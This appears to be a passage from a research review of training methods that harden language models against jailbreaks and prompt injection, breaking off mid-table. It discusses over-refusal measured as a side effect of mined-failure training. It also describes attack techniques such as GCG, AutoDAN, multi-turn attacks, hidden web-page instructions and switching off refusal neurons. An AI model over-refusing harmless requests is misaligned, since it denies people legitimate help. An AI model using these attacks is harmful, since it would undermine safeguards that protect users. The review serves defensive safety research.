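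Judges' scores differ most for models that already refuse well. Yu and colleagues measured one defended model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak as 6.8 percent with Qwen3Guard, the judge they had used in training, and 25.7 percent with each of two other judges. They attribute the very low figures to scoring a model with the judge it trained against. But when they trained another version with a different judge, its rate under Qwen3Guard was still 7.4 percent, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in how lenient the judges are.

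### Training on the prompts a model fails most often

Self-Mined Hardness is a simple way to turn mined failures into training data. Gupta and colleagues ran it on two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in five steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model for each of the 5,000 attack prompts.
2. Have three classifiers label every answer as harmful or not, and go with the majority.
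3. Compute each prompt's harmful rate, and keep the prompts whose rate is above 0 and below 1.
4. For each remaining prompt, pick one of the model's own safe answers at random as the target.
5. Sort the prompts from the highest harmful rate to the lowest, and fine-tune the model on the top half with LoRA.

The harmful rate of a prompt $p$ with $K$ sampled answers is

$$hr(p) = \frac{1}{K}\,\big|\{\,i : \bar{J}(p, r_i) = \text{harmful}\,\}\big|$$

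where $r_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $\bar{J}$ is the majority verdict. With 16 harmful answers out of 64, the rate is 0.25. A prompt with a rate of 0 gives the model nothing to correct, and a prompt with a rate of 1 leaves no safe answer to use as a target. The rule kept 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. It dropped only 5 and 8 prompts because every answer was harmful.

The top half contained prompts that had drawn a harmful answer at least 6 times in 64 from the 8B model, and at least 8 times from the 3B model. Nearly two in five prompts in the bottom half had done so exactly once. A judge's mistake could most easily have created these single failures, which is a second reason to leave them out.

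The method uses the harmful answers only to score prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the safe answer more probable, but the loss has no term that makes the harmful answer less probable. Every eligible prompt has at least one safe and one harmful answer, so the same search would supply pairs for DPO, but Gupta and colleagues did not test preference training.

The table gives their main results in percent, with the 8B model's result first in each cell and the 3B model's second. Lookalikes are harmless WildJailbreak prompts that use the role-play, personas and hypothetical framings of a jailbreak.

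| Training data | Attack success | Refusal of lookalikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
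| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Training on mined failures alone cut attack success to 1–3 percent, but the models largely learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 14–22 percent to 74–94 percent. The 3B model also refused about half of plain harmless requests. Training on harmless prompts alone raised refusal of the lookalikes by only 3 to 10 points, so the mined data caused most of the increase.

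The same control makes the safety gain from mined failures look smaller in the 3B model. Fine-tuning that model on harmless prompts alone reduced attack success from 20.1 to 11.8 percent, which is over 40 percent of the reduction from training on the hardest half. The control had no such effect in the 8B model.

To reduce the over-refusal, Gupta and colleagues alternated the mined prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, each paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. Refusal of lookalikes fell to 30–51 percent in the 8B model and 52–72 percent in the 3B model, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. No mixed version beats an unmixed one on both measures, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed versions as strictly better trade-offs. On another attack collection, WildGuardMix, attack success was 4.4 percent for the 8B model trained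 on random failures plus lookalikes, compared with 3.2 percent for the original model.

The remaining over-refusal may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues chose the lookalikes. They sampled four answers to each lookalike and kept it only if at least one answer was helpful, because the training target had to come from the model. About 9 percent of the lookalikes failed this test with the 8B model. The training data therefore left out the harmless prompts that the model refused most consistently, which it most needed to learn to answer. A stronger model could write the missing answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest this for the harmful prompts that always succeed, although there are far fewer of those.

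Choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones mattered mainly in the mixed versions, where it lowered attack success by about 3 points in both models but raised refusal of lookalikes by 11 to 19 points. Training on harder prompts thus mostly makes the model refuse more. Both models belong to the Llama-3 family, and the results come from a single random seed, so the 3-point drop is only suggestive.

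### Retraining the paths that attacks use

Self-Mined Hardness allows training to adjust any weights its LoRA adapters cover. Wang and colleagues instead try to find and retrain the specific parameters that successful attacks activate. Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), is based on their finding that jailbreaks activate parameters that earlier unlearning had not erased. JPU repeats three stages until training ends.

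The first stage finds attacks that currently work. Wang and colleagues start with a buffer of about 200 attacks from three families, which use code, rewritten prompts, or strings of characters added to the request. They sample a batch and compute the model's loss on a fixed refusal such as "I cannot assist", which is high when the model is unlikely to write that refusal. They keep the attacks with a loss above 0.5 (for a single token, a probability below about 61 percent) and discard the rest. They then add variations of the remaining attacks by altering the harmful request.

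The filter is fast because the model doesn't have to write an answer. But it only finds candidates for mined failures, because it doesn't check whether the model would give a harmful answer. A model with a high loss on the fixed sentence might still refuse in different words.

The second stage traces the paths. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with agreement, so the method starts from the score of the token "Sure" in the last layer and works backwards. Each neuron $i$ in the MLP of layer $l$ gets a flow score:

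$$\mathrm{Flow}^{(l,i)} = |W^{(l,i)}| \cdot |A^{(l,i)} \odot \nabla A^{(l,i)}|$$

- $W$ is the neuron's weight and $A$ its activation.
- $\nabla A$ is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would change the score of "Sure".
- $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

A neuron scores highly if it is active, has large weights and affects whether the model agrees. The method also computes this score on ordinary text and subtracts it, so it is less likely to select neurons that are important for general use. A mask $M_t$ then marks the 0.05 percent of connections with the largest difference.

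The third stage changes the weights under three constraints, each with its own loss. $L_h$ rewards a standard refusal. $L_s$ pulls the model's activations towards the average activation of a set of safe examples. $L_u$ is the ordinary prediction loss on general text, which protects the model's other abilities. One training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\nabla_\theta(L_h + \beta L_s) \odot M_t + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_u\right]$$

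where $\eta$ is the step size, $\beta = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$. Because of the mask, the two safety losses change only the traced connections, while $L_u$ can change any weight.

The results differ sharply between the two models that Wang and colleagues tested. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, before and after JPU. The mixed set is the 70,000 prompts on which they had also tested earlier unlearning.

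| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which searches for a string of characters | 11.54 → 0.58 | 9.04 → 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts | 20.77 → 3.46 | 18.65 → 5.77 |
| Changed sampling settings | 19.00 → 1.00 | 17.00 → 4.00 |
| Mixed set | 21.15 → 4.44 | 16.43 → 12.20 |

On the mixed set, JPU reduced attack success by 79 percent in Llama-2 but only 26 percent in Llama-3. The other five defences that Wang and colleagues compared also did poorly on Llama-3, leaving attack success at 14 to 16 percent, so the problem is not specific to JPU. But Wang and colleagues tested JPU's components only on Llama-2, so those tests don't explain the weak result on Llama-3.

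Despite its size, the mixed set is also not fully independent of the buffer. Its attacks use the same small pool of harmful requests, and five of its six attack methods also supplied the buffer. Wang and colleagues used different templates for training and testing, and argue that there is no overlap because the test consists of complete jailbreak prompts. The 4.44 percent figure is therefore good evidence about new variants of familiar attacks. The sixth method, "Jailbroken", is a better test of generalisation. Its attacks rarely succeeded after JPU, but without a rate for the original model it is unclear how much the training contributed.

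With JPU, refusals on XSTest fell from 28.8 to 22.4 percent in Llama-2 and from 3.2 to 1.6 percent in Llama-3. This looks much better than Gupta and colleagues' results, but XSTest consists of short questions with alarming words, whereas the lookalikes imitate the form of a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues did not report a test on such lookalikes, where mined data did the most damage.

In component tests on Llama-2, the full method left attack success at 4.4 percent. Masking random connections instead of the traced ones left it at 20.0 percent, hardly better than no training, so the tracing is essential. Never refreshing the buffer raised attack success to 7.9 percent, and removing the constraint on activations raised it only to 4.9 percent.

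### Why mining has to be repeated

A mined failure belongs to a particular version of the model. Training changes the model, so some recorded attacks stop working and others may start to. This is why refreshing the buffer helps, but small changes to known attacks apparently can't make up for types of attack that were missing from the start. Wang and colleagues tested JPU against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up a library of strategies and initially succeeded 63.7 percent of the time. With only code-based attacks in the buffer, refreshing made little difference, as AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.0 percent of the time with a refreshed buffer and 33.1 percent with a fixed one. With all three families of attack in the buffer, the rates were 12.7 percent refreshed and 21.5 percent fixed.

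Co-training goes further by replacing the buffer with a second language model, which learns to write attacks. The attacker and defender take turns: one trains while the other stays fixed. Several 2026 systems do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model in training writes a group of answers, a judge gives each a reward $r$, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

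$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If a defender gives three safe answers with reward 1 and one harmful answer with reward 0, the safe answers get +0.58 each and the harmful one gets −1.73. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all four answers have the same reward, the defender learns nothing from the group. Self-Mined Hardness likewise can use only prompts that fail sometimes but not always.

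In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that if both models start untrained, the defender easily deflects the weak attacks and gets little useful feedback. They trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two models every ten steps. They also rewarded the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests.

Their defender was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training it against a 14B attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 85.9 to 21.2 percent, but also reduced the share of harmless lookalikes it answered from 99.2 to 88.8 percent. A 7B attacker produced a defender that was less robust, with attack success of 31.7 percent, but that over-refused less, answering 95.6 percent of the lookalikes. Even the defender trained against the 14B attacker over-refused much less than the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison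 is loose because the original Qwen model refused almost no lookalikes, while the original Llama models refused about a fifth of them.

The attacker also settled on a narrow set of framings, which is a problem if the attacker is the only source of training data. DAN, a collection of role-play prompts from online forums, still succeeded 24.0 percent of the time against the defender, down from 39.3. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow attacks may explain why DAN still worked this often. They tried two methods to keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither restored a real variety of strategies.

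Yu and colleagues address this directly in DACE by rewarding the attacker for trying different strategies. They divide attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role-play, slang or false authority, which makes 120 cells. An archive $\mathcal{A}$ stores successful attacks, and a new attack $x$ earns a diversity reward of

$$R_{div}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x\}}) - H(p_{\mathcal{A}})}{\max_b\left[H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x_b\}}) - H(p_{\mathcal{A}})\right] + \varepsilon}\right)$$

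$H$ is entropy, which is higher when the archive is spread more evenly over the cells. The numerator is the increase in entropy from adding $x$, and the denominator is the largest increase that an attack in any cell $b$ could give ($\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero). An attack in the emptiest cell scores about 1, and an attack in a crowded cell scores little or nothing, however original its wording.

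The second problem is forgetting. As the attacker moves to new strategies, the defender may lose its resistance to old ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) deals with this by replaying past attacks on which the defender did badly. Yu and colleagues do the same but also keep an estimate of how dangerous each stored attack still is. If an attack has $s$ successes and $f$ failures on record, the estimate is

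$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack has one success and no failures, so its estimate is 0.67. Before each round, both counts shrink by 10 percent so that old evidence counts for less. If the defender refuses the attack in the next round, the success count $s$ is 0.9, the failure count $f$ is 1, and the estimate drops to 0.49. After another refusal, it drops to 0.38. The method removes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. In this example, that happens at the second refusal, so one lucky refusal does not remove the attack. To choose which attacks to replay, the method draws a random value for each from the distribution around its estimate and takes the highest. This occasionally gives attacks with little evidence another try.

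To measure forgetting, Yu and colleagues tested the final defender against 4,000 attacks that the archive had stored around each of three points in training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and how much of the grid the attacks filled by step 300.

| Version | Cells filled | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
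| Without replay | 99.1 | 24.5 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Without diversity reward | 34.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.7 |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best against the final defender, as we would expect if it had forgotten how to resist them. The overall difference of 24.5 against 7.3 percent is weaker evidence than this trend, because the defender might never have learned to resist those attacks. Yu and colleagues' formal definition of forgetting also requires the attacks' earlier success rate, which the table does not include. Each row comes from a single training run with its own archive.

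The diversity reward makes the attacks cover more of the grid. Without it, the defender still resisted old attacks fairly well, but the attacks had covered only a third of the grid. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 15.0 percent without the diversity reward, 16.0 percent without replay and 6.8 percent with both.

An attacker that stops finding new attacks can also make a defender look safer than it is. After 300 steps of MAGIC, an earlier co-training method, the attacker's average success rate against four models it had not trained with was 14.3 percent. An untrained attacker's rate was 33.5 percent, and the DACE attacker's was 67.7 percent. A low attack success rate during co-training is therefore evidence of a safer defender only if the same attacker still succeeds against other models.

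Even with both improvements, attacks from outside the training loop remained effective. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.8 percent of the time against the DACE-trained Qwen2.5-7B, down from 75.0 percent. Another attack spreads its request over several turns of conversation, and with ten strategies to try for each request, its success rate fell from 94.9 to 79.1 percent. The defender still answered 99.4 percent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, according to Qwen3Guard. One likely reason is that DACE also mines over-refusals, by having its attacker rewrite harmless requests until the defender wrongly refuses them.

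### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old skills

Mining can only find failures that the search reaches, so its value against future attacks depends on how much those attacks differ from earlier ones. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a reusable element of an attack, such as adopting a persona or presenting a request as fiction. If they are right, a developer can train on combinations of a limited set of skills instead of having to anticipate every attack.

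Dabas and colleagues analysed 32 papers on attacks published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills and compressed them into a small dictionary, and language models described the entries. They found that combinations of a few earlier skills could explain attacks that had not contributed to the dictionary, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

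This evidence is weaker than it seems. A larger dictionary can usually describe anything at least as well as a smaller one, so we should expect some improvement. Describing a new attack in terms of old skills is also easier than predicting it. The training result is more convincing. Dabas and colleagues trained models on varied combinations of skills and found substantially better resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, with little over-refusal. Covering more skills mattered more than adding data.

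More varied attacks also helped in the previous experiments. JPU resisted AutoDAN-Turbo much better when its buffer contained more families of attack, and DACE improved when its attacker covered more of the grid. But a list of strategies is not enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues gave MAGIC's attacker their grid without the reward for covering it, attack success against the resulting defender fell only from 19.8 to 19.3 percent. WildTeaming had already combined tactics in 2024, but it collected them from users. The newer methods use training to search for combinations that a particular defender handles badly.

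The main argument against the hypothesis is that the set of skills may keep growing. If more capable models understand more formats, as Wei and colleagues argued, an attack through a new format might use a skill that no earlier attack needed. Researchers also built heavily on each other's attacks during the two years the papers cover, so their attacks would share more skills with earlier ones than a determined outsider's would.

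### What AI companies report

OpenAI and Google describe retraining deployed models on attacks that automated testing found. Their accounts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. The user's request is legitimate, so the safe response is usually to ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task. The preferred answer in a failure pair here would therefore be the completed task, not a refusal.

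OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated tests of the agent in its Atlas browser, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. When the attacker finds a promising technique, OpenAI uses it in adversarial training. According to a statement quoted by ITPro, the company continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is what the research papers call mining, including the repeated search as the model changes. TechInformed reports that OpenAI shipped an adversarially trained model for Atlas after this testing uncovered a new class of attacks.

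Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process for Gemini. The company built an automated system to probe the model's defences because finding weaknesses by hand was slow. SecurityWeek reports that it then fine-tuned Gemini on many realistic scenarios containing injections the system had generated, so that the model would follow the user's original request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds that the attacks run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Testing each new version with attacks that worked on earlier ones would also reveal whether the model had forgotten how to resist them. For its Workspace products, Google also uses human red-teaming and attacks reported through internal and external programmes. These sources could supply strategies that an automated attacker has stopped trying.

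OpenAI does not expect this process to end. It says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

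## Finding failures by switching off the refusal route

A search with prompts can only find failures that its prompts cause. Someone who has a model's weights can cause others by disabling the neurons that refusal depends on. In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues simulate this attack to produce training data. Their method, dynamic routing adaptive alignment (DRAA), has three steps:

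1. Find the MLP neurons that seem to support refusal. These make up the refusal route.
2. Switch them off, and collect the harmful requests that the model then stops refusing.
3. Train the model with DPO to prefer its original refusals to the answers from step 2, without changing the weights of the refusal route.

The aim is to create a compensating route, a part of the network that can still produce refusal when the original route is disabled.

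### Locating the refusal route

Li and colleagues run the model on a set of harmful requests from three collections and a set of harmless reasoning questions. For every MLP neuron, they compute the average activation on each set and use the difference between these averages to calculate two scores.

The effect size (ES) compares the difference with how much the neuron's activation varies between prompts:

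$$ES_{l,j} = \frac{\bar{a}^{u}_{l,j} - \bar{a}^{s}_{l,j}}{\sigma^{p}_{l,j} + \epsilon}$$

The safety activation shift (SAS) compares it with the differences for the other neurons in the same layer:

$$d_{l,j} = \bar{a}^{u}_{l,j} - \bar{a}^{s}_{l,j}, \qquad SAS_{l,j} = \frac{d_{l,j} - m_l}{s_l + \epsilon}$$

- $\bar{a}^{u}_{l,j}$ and $\bar{a}^{s}_{l,j}$ are the average activations of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ on unsafe and safe prompts.
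- $\sigma^{p}_{l,j}$ is the neuron's standard deviation, pooled over both sets.
- $d_{l,j}$ is the difference between those averages, and $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences across the layer.
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

A neuron joins the route if its effect size is above 3.0, or if its activation shift is above 2.0 and it is more active on harmful prompts. Suppose that the differences in a layer have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Four neurons in that layer might look like this:

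| Neuron | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Standard deviation | ES | SAS | In the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | Yes |
| B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | No |

Li and colleagues write that a route neuron should respond to harmful prompts both strongly and consistently, but their formula selects every neuron that passes either test. It therefore includes neuron B, which responds strongly but varies a lot, and neuron C, which responds weakly but very consistently.

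The effect size threshold is strict. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a neuron with an effect size of 3 would sort 93 percent of prompts correctly using a cutoff halfway between the two sets' means.

DRAA's route is only a list of neurons in different layers, not a known path through the network, because DRAA doesn't test whether one neuron in the list affects another. Li and colleagues took the idea from *TraceRouter* (2026), which does follow the influence of selected features into later layers.

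Both scores also measure how a neuron responds to harmful prompts, not whether it supports refusal. The harmful requests and the reasoning questions differ in subject and style, so a neuron that responds to talk of crime could score highly without affecting refusal. Closely matched prompts reduce this problem. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) locates safety neurons with TwinBreak, a pruning attack that compares pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording and structure.

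### The mining rule

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't prove that refusal needs the route, so they test this for each prompt. The intact model writes an answer $y_{ori}$ to a harmful request. They then set every neuron in the route to zero, and the model writes a second answer, $y_{cut}$. A safety evaluator $g$ gives each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. DRAA keeps the prompt only if

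$$g(y_{ori}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad g(y_{cut}) = 0$$

There are four possible outcomes:

| Intact model | Route switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Kept, because refusal seems to depend on the route |
| Safe | Safe | Dropped, because refusal survives without the route |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Dropped, because the model fails even when intact |
| Unsafe | Safe | Dropped, because the route was not what kept the model safe |

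The rule drops every prompt that the intact model already answers harmfully. Self-Mined Hardness and the other prompt-based methods look for these failures, so the two kinds of mining complement each other. The exclusion matters most for models that already refuse poorly. With nothing switched off, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to 60 of 313 test prompts, and prompts like those would supply no failure pairs. DRAA reduced that number to one and ordinary preference training reduced it to five, so this part of the improvement probably doesn't require mined failures.

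The rule also drops prompts that the model still refuses with the route off. This makes sense if the goal is to fix failures, but the model already has some backup for these prompts, and the mined data contains no examples that would help preserve it.

A kept prompt is better evidence about the route than the two scores, but it isn't conclusive, because switching off thousands of neurons might disrupt refusal regardless of which ones they were. The obvious control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons and count how many prompts the model still refuses. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) includes such a control for the safety neurons it locates, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

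Chance can also produce apparent failures if the model samples its answers. Suppose a prompt has a 10 percent chance of getting a harmful answer whether the route is on or off. The rule would keep about 9 percent of such prompts (0.9 × 0.1) because they happened to get a safe answer and then a harmful one, even though the route has no effect on them. Sampling several answers in each condition would remove most of these cases.

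### When the answer is neither a refusal nor harmful

Switching off neurons can damage a model's ability to write. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko avoid removing all safety neurons at once partly because doing so weakens the model on unrelated tasks. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed increasing shares of neurons from a small Llama model they had trained to resist pruning. When they removed 10 percent, a second model classified all of the Llama model's answers as invalid text.

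A gibberish answer is not harmful, but DRAA may still count it as a failure, because Li and colleagues define a score of 0 as "an unsafe or non-refusal response". The resulting pair would train the model to prefer a refusal to gibberish, which the intact model almost certainly does already. DPO would still give the pair full weight at the start, because its loss measures changes from the reference model and so begins at the same value for every pair. Some of the training would then go toward making improbable text even less probable.

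The definition causes a similar problem with harmless redirections. A model asked how to write fake reviews might instead explain how to ask customers for honest ones. Li and colleagues count such redirections as successes when describing the behaviour of their trained models, but the same answer would be a failure under a strict reading of the mining rule. It would then become the rejected answer in a pair, and the model would learn to avoid it.

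How often these cases occur depends on the evaluator. StrongREJECT's own scorer gives a harm score of 0 to any answer without useful harmful information, so gibberish would count as safe and the prompt would be dropped. With a search for refusal phrases, gibberish would count as harmful and the prompt would stay. Such searches can also miss real refusals. The classifier in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of language models with layers removed, at first missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. In DRAA, missing a refusal from the intact model would only lose a prompt, but missing one from the model with its refusal route off would be worse, because that refusal would become the rejected answer.

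A separate coherence check, like the one Ying and colleagues used, would filter out gibberish. The miner would then keep a prompt only if the second answer was both readable and harmful.

### From two answers to a failure pair

Each remaining prompt $x$ gives one failure pair:

$$(x, y^+, y^-) = (x, y_{ori}, y_{cut})$$

The preferred answer $y^+$ is the intact model's refusal, and the rejected answer $y^-$ is the same model's output with the refusal route switched off. Both answers use the same prompt and decoding settings, so they differ mainly in whether the route was active. In an ordinary preference dataset, the two answers may also differ in length, style or the model that produced them, and DPO can learn those differences instead.

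Li and colleagues repeat the failure pairs and mix them with 500 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human judgments about which of two answers is better. In experiments on a model that reads images as well as text, too little repetition substantially increased attack success.

To see how DPO uses a failure pair, take $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments. The loss starts at 0.693. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 15. Then

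$$\beta\,[5 - (-15)] = 0.1 \times 20 = 2, \qquad -\log \sigma(2) = 0.127$$

These changes can be small for each token, even though they make the harmful answer about 3 million times less probable. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a drop of 15 across 100 tokens lowers each token's probability by only 14 percent on average.

The pair's influence on training, measured by the gradient with respect to the difference in log-probabilities, is $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is that difference relative to the reference. It falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.012 when $\Delta$ is 20. A larger $\beta$ would make it fall after smaller changes to the model. In the same tests on the image-reading model, very large values of $\beta$ also made the defence much weaker.

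The loss can be low even when the refusal has become less probable. If the refusal's log-probability fell by 5 and the harmful answer's fell by 25, the difference would still be 20 and the loss would still be 0.127.

### Locking the route without switching it off

Ordinary DPO can change any trainable weight, so it might lower the loss by strengthening the refusal route that an attacker would remove. Li and colleagues therefore lock the route. They divide the parameters into those attached to the route's neurons, $\theta_S$, and the rest, $\theta_R$, and train only the second group:

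$$\theta_R^* = \arg\min_{\theta_R} \mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta_S, \theta_R), \qquad \theta_S \text{ fixed}$$

In practice, training updates LoRA corrections $BA$, with the gradients for the locked neurons set to zero. This is enough to keep the weights leading into a locked neuron unchanged, because they correspond to one row of $B$, which normally starts at zero and therefore stays at zero.

For the weights leading out of a neuron, the correction is $B$ multiplied by one column of $A$. $A$ normally starts with random values, so even if that column never changed, the correction would become nonzero as soon as training changed $B$. Li and colleagues therefore also set the column to zero at the start.

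The refusal route stays active throughout DPO and in the finished model. The method switches it off only to generate the rejected answers. Although DRAA's name includes "dynamic routing", the model has no component that detects an attack or chooses another route. Any compensating route is part of the trained weights and is always on.

If the route stays active during training, locking its neurons' weights doesn't fix their output, because training can still change the earlier layers that feed them. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a locked weight of 2. If training raises that input from 1 to 1.5, the neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3. This could strengthen refusal and lower the loss, but the gain would disappear once an attacker switched the neuron off. Li and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee that the learning survives removal of the route, but it assumes that the route's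 contribution stays fixed.

The model is also never trained to refuse with the route off. DPO makes the harmful answers less likely in the intact model, and the hope is that the new weights also make them less likely when the route is off. Testing this requires attacking the trained model.

It is also unclear how often ordinary DPO strengthens the old route. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that DPO made small changes to activations across all MLP neurons instead of relying on a few toxic ones. That study examined toxic language rather than refusal, but if refusal training behaves similarly, ordinary DPO might make some models harder to attack without any locking.

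### Results when an attacker removes the route

Li and colleagues tested DRAA on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT, which were not used in training. Their main attack recomputes both scores on the trained model, takes neurons alternately from the top of each ranking until it has about 3,700, and sets them to zero. Recomputing the scores matters because a model that had only moved refusal to new neurons could survive the loss of the old ones. LLaMA-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified the answers, and people reviewed ambiguous cases.

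The table shows how many of the 313 prompts got a harmful answer after this attack. Ordinary preference training uses DPO without locking. SafeNeuron is an earlier method that also freezes the neurons it identifies but doesn't mine failures.

| Model | Original | Ordinary preference training | SafeNeuron | DRAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 51 |
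| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 11 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 22 |

DRAA has the lowest number in every row. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate is 89 percent on the original model, 58 percent with SafeNeuron and 8 percent with DRAA. Before the attack, the original model gave 14 harmful answers and the DRAA version gave none.

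Llama-3.2-3B is an important exception. Ordinary DPO reduced the number of harmful answers under attack from 176 to 22 out of 313 prompts. DRAA reduced it to 12, but a difference of ten could easily be due to chance. In this model, ordinary DPO evidently did more than strengthen neurons that the attack could find and remove. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, it eliminated harmful answers in the intact model but barely helped against the attack, so the case for a method like DRAA depends on the model.

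The comparison with the other methods has a further weakness. Li and colleagues say that they trained the other methods on the same sources of data and located the attack's targets separately in each. But all 18 counts for ordinary preference training and SafeNeuron are identical to those that Ying and colleagues say they copied from SafeNeuron's publication. Independent runs would be unlikely to match so exactly, so Li and colleagues probably copied these numbers too. If they did, the training data and details of the attack may differ between the columns.

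Repeating such an attack can give quite different numbers. When Ying and colleagues ran SafeNeuron's published attack on undefended models, they counted 236 harmful answers for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the 176 originally reported, and 210 for Gemma-7B, compared with 62. For Qwen2.5-7B, they got the same number, 279. Variation of this size could easily explain DRAA's leads over SafeNeuron in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, but would not easily explain its lead of 157 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B.

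### Whether the attacked models still work

A low count of harmful answers can also mean that the attack has damaged the model. LLaMA-Guard checks for harmful content, so this test would probably count gibberish as a success for the defence, even though the same output counts as a failure during mining.

One result suggests checking for this. In the DRAA version of Qwen2.5-3B, removing only the neurons chosen by effect size produced 66 harmful answers. Also removing the neurons chosen by activation shift lowered the count to 51. Removing the larger set may have left the model less able to write a useful harmful answer, or that set may have included some neurons that promote agreement.

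Li and colleagues measured general ability only in the intact models. For a related method, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured it after an attack in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. After an attack of the same size, their version of Qwen2.5-7B still answered all harmless requests, and its score on the science questions of the ARC benchmark fell by only 1.4 points. This check matters because a version with a different setting gave no harmful answers under attack but answered only 32.5 percent of harmless requests.

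In the intact models, DRAA raised over-refusal on XSTest only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 4.0 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts rose much more, from 76.5 to 95.0 percent in Qwen and from 71.5 to 98.5 percent in Llama. Li and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which caused the most trouble for Self-Mined Hardness. DRAA may do better on them because its failure pairs come from changes to the network, not from jailbreak prompts.

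### Separating mining from locking

Li and colleagues tested two partial versions of DRAA on the 8B Llama model. They call the model Llama-3.2-8B, but Meta released no text model of that size in the 3.2 series. The table gives attack success in percent, and its last row gives accuracy on ARC without an attack.

| Test | No defence | Static freeze | Unlocked DPO | Full DRAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
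| No attack | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| ES neurons removed | 49.20 | 2.56 | 8.31 | 0.64 |
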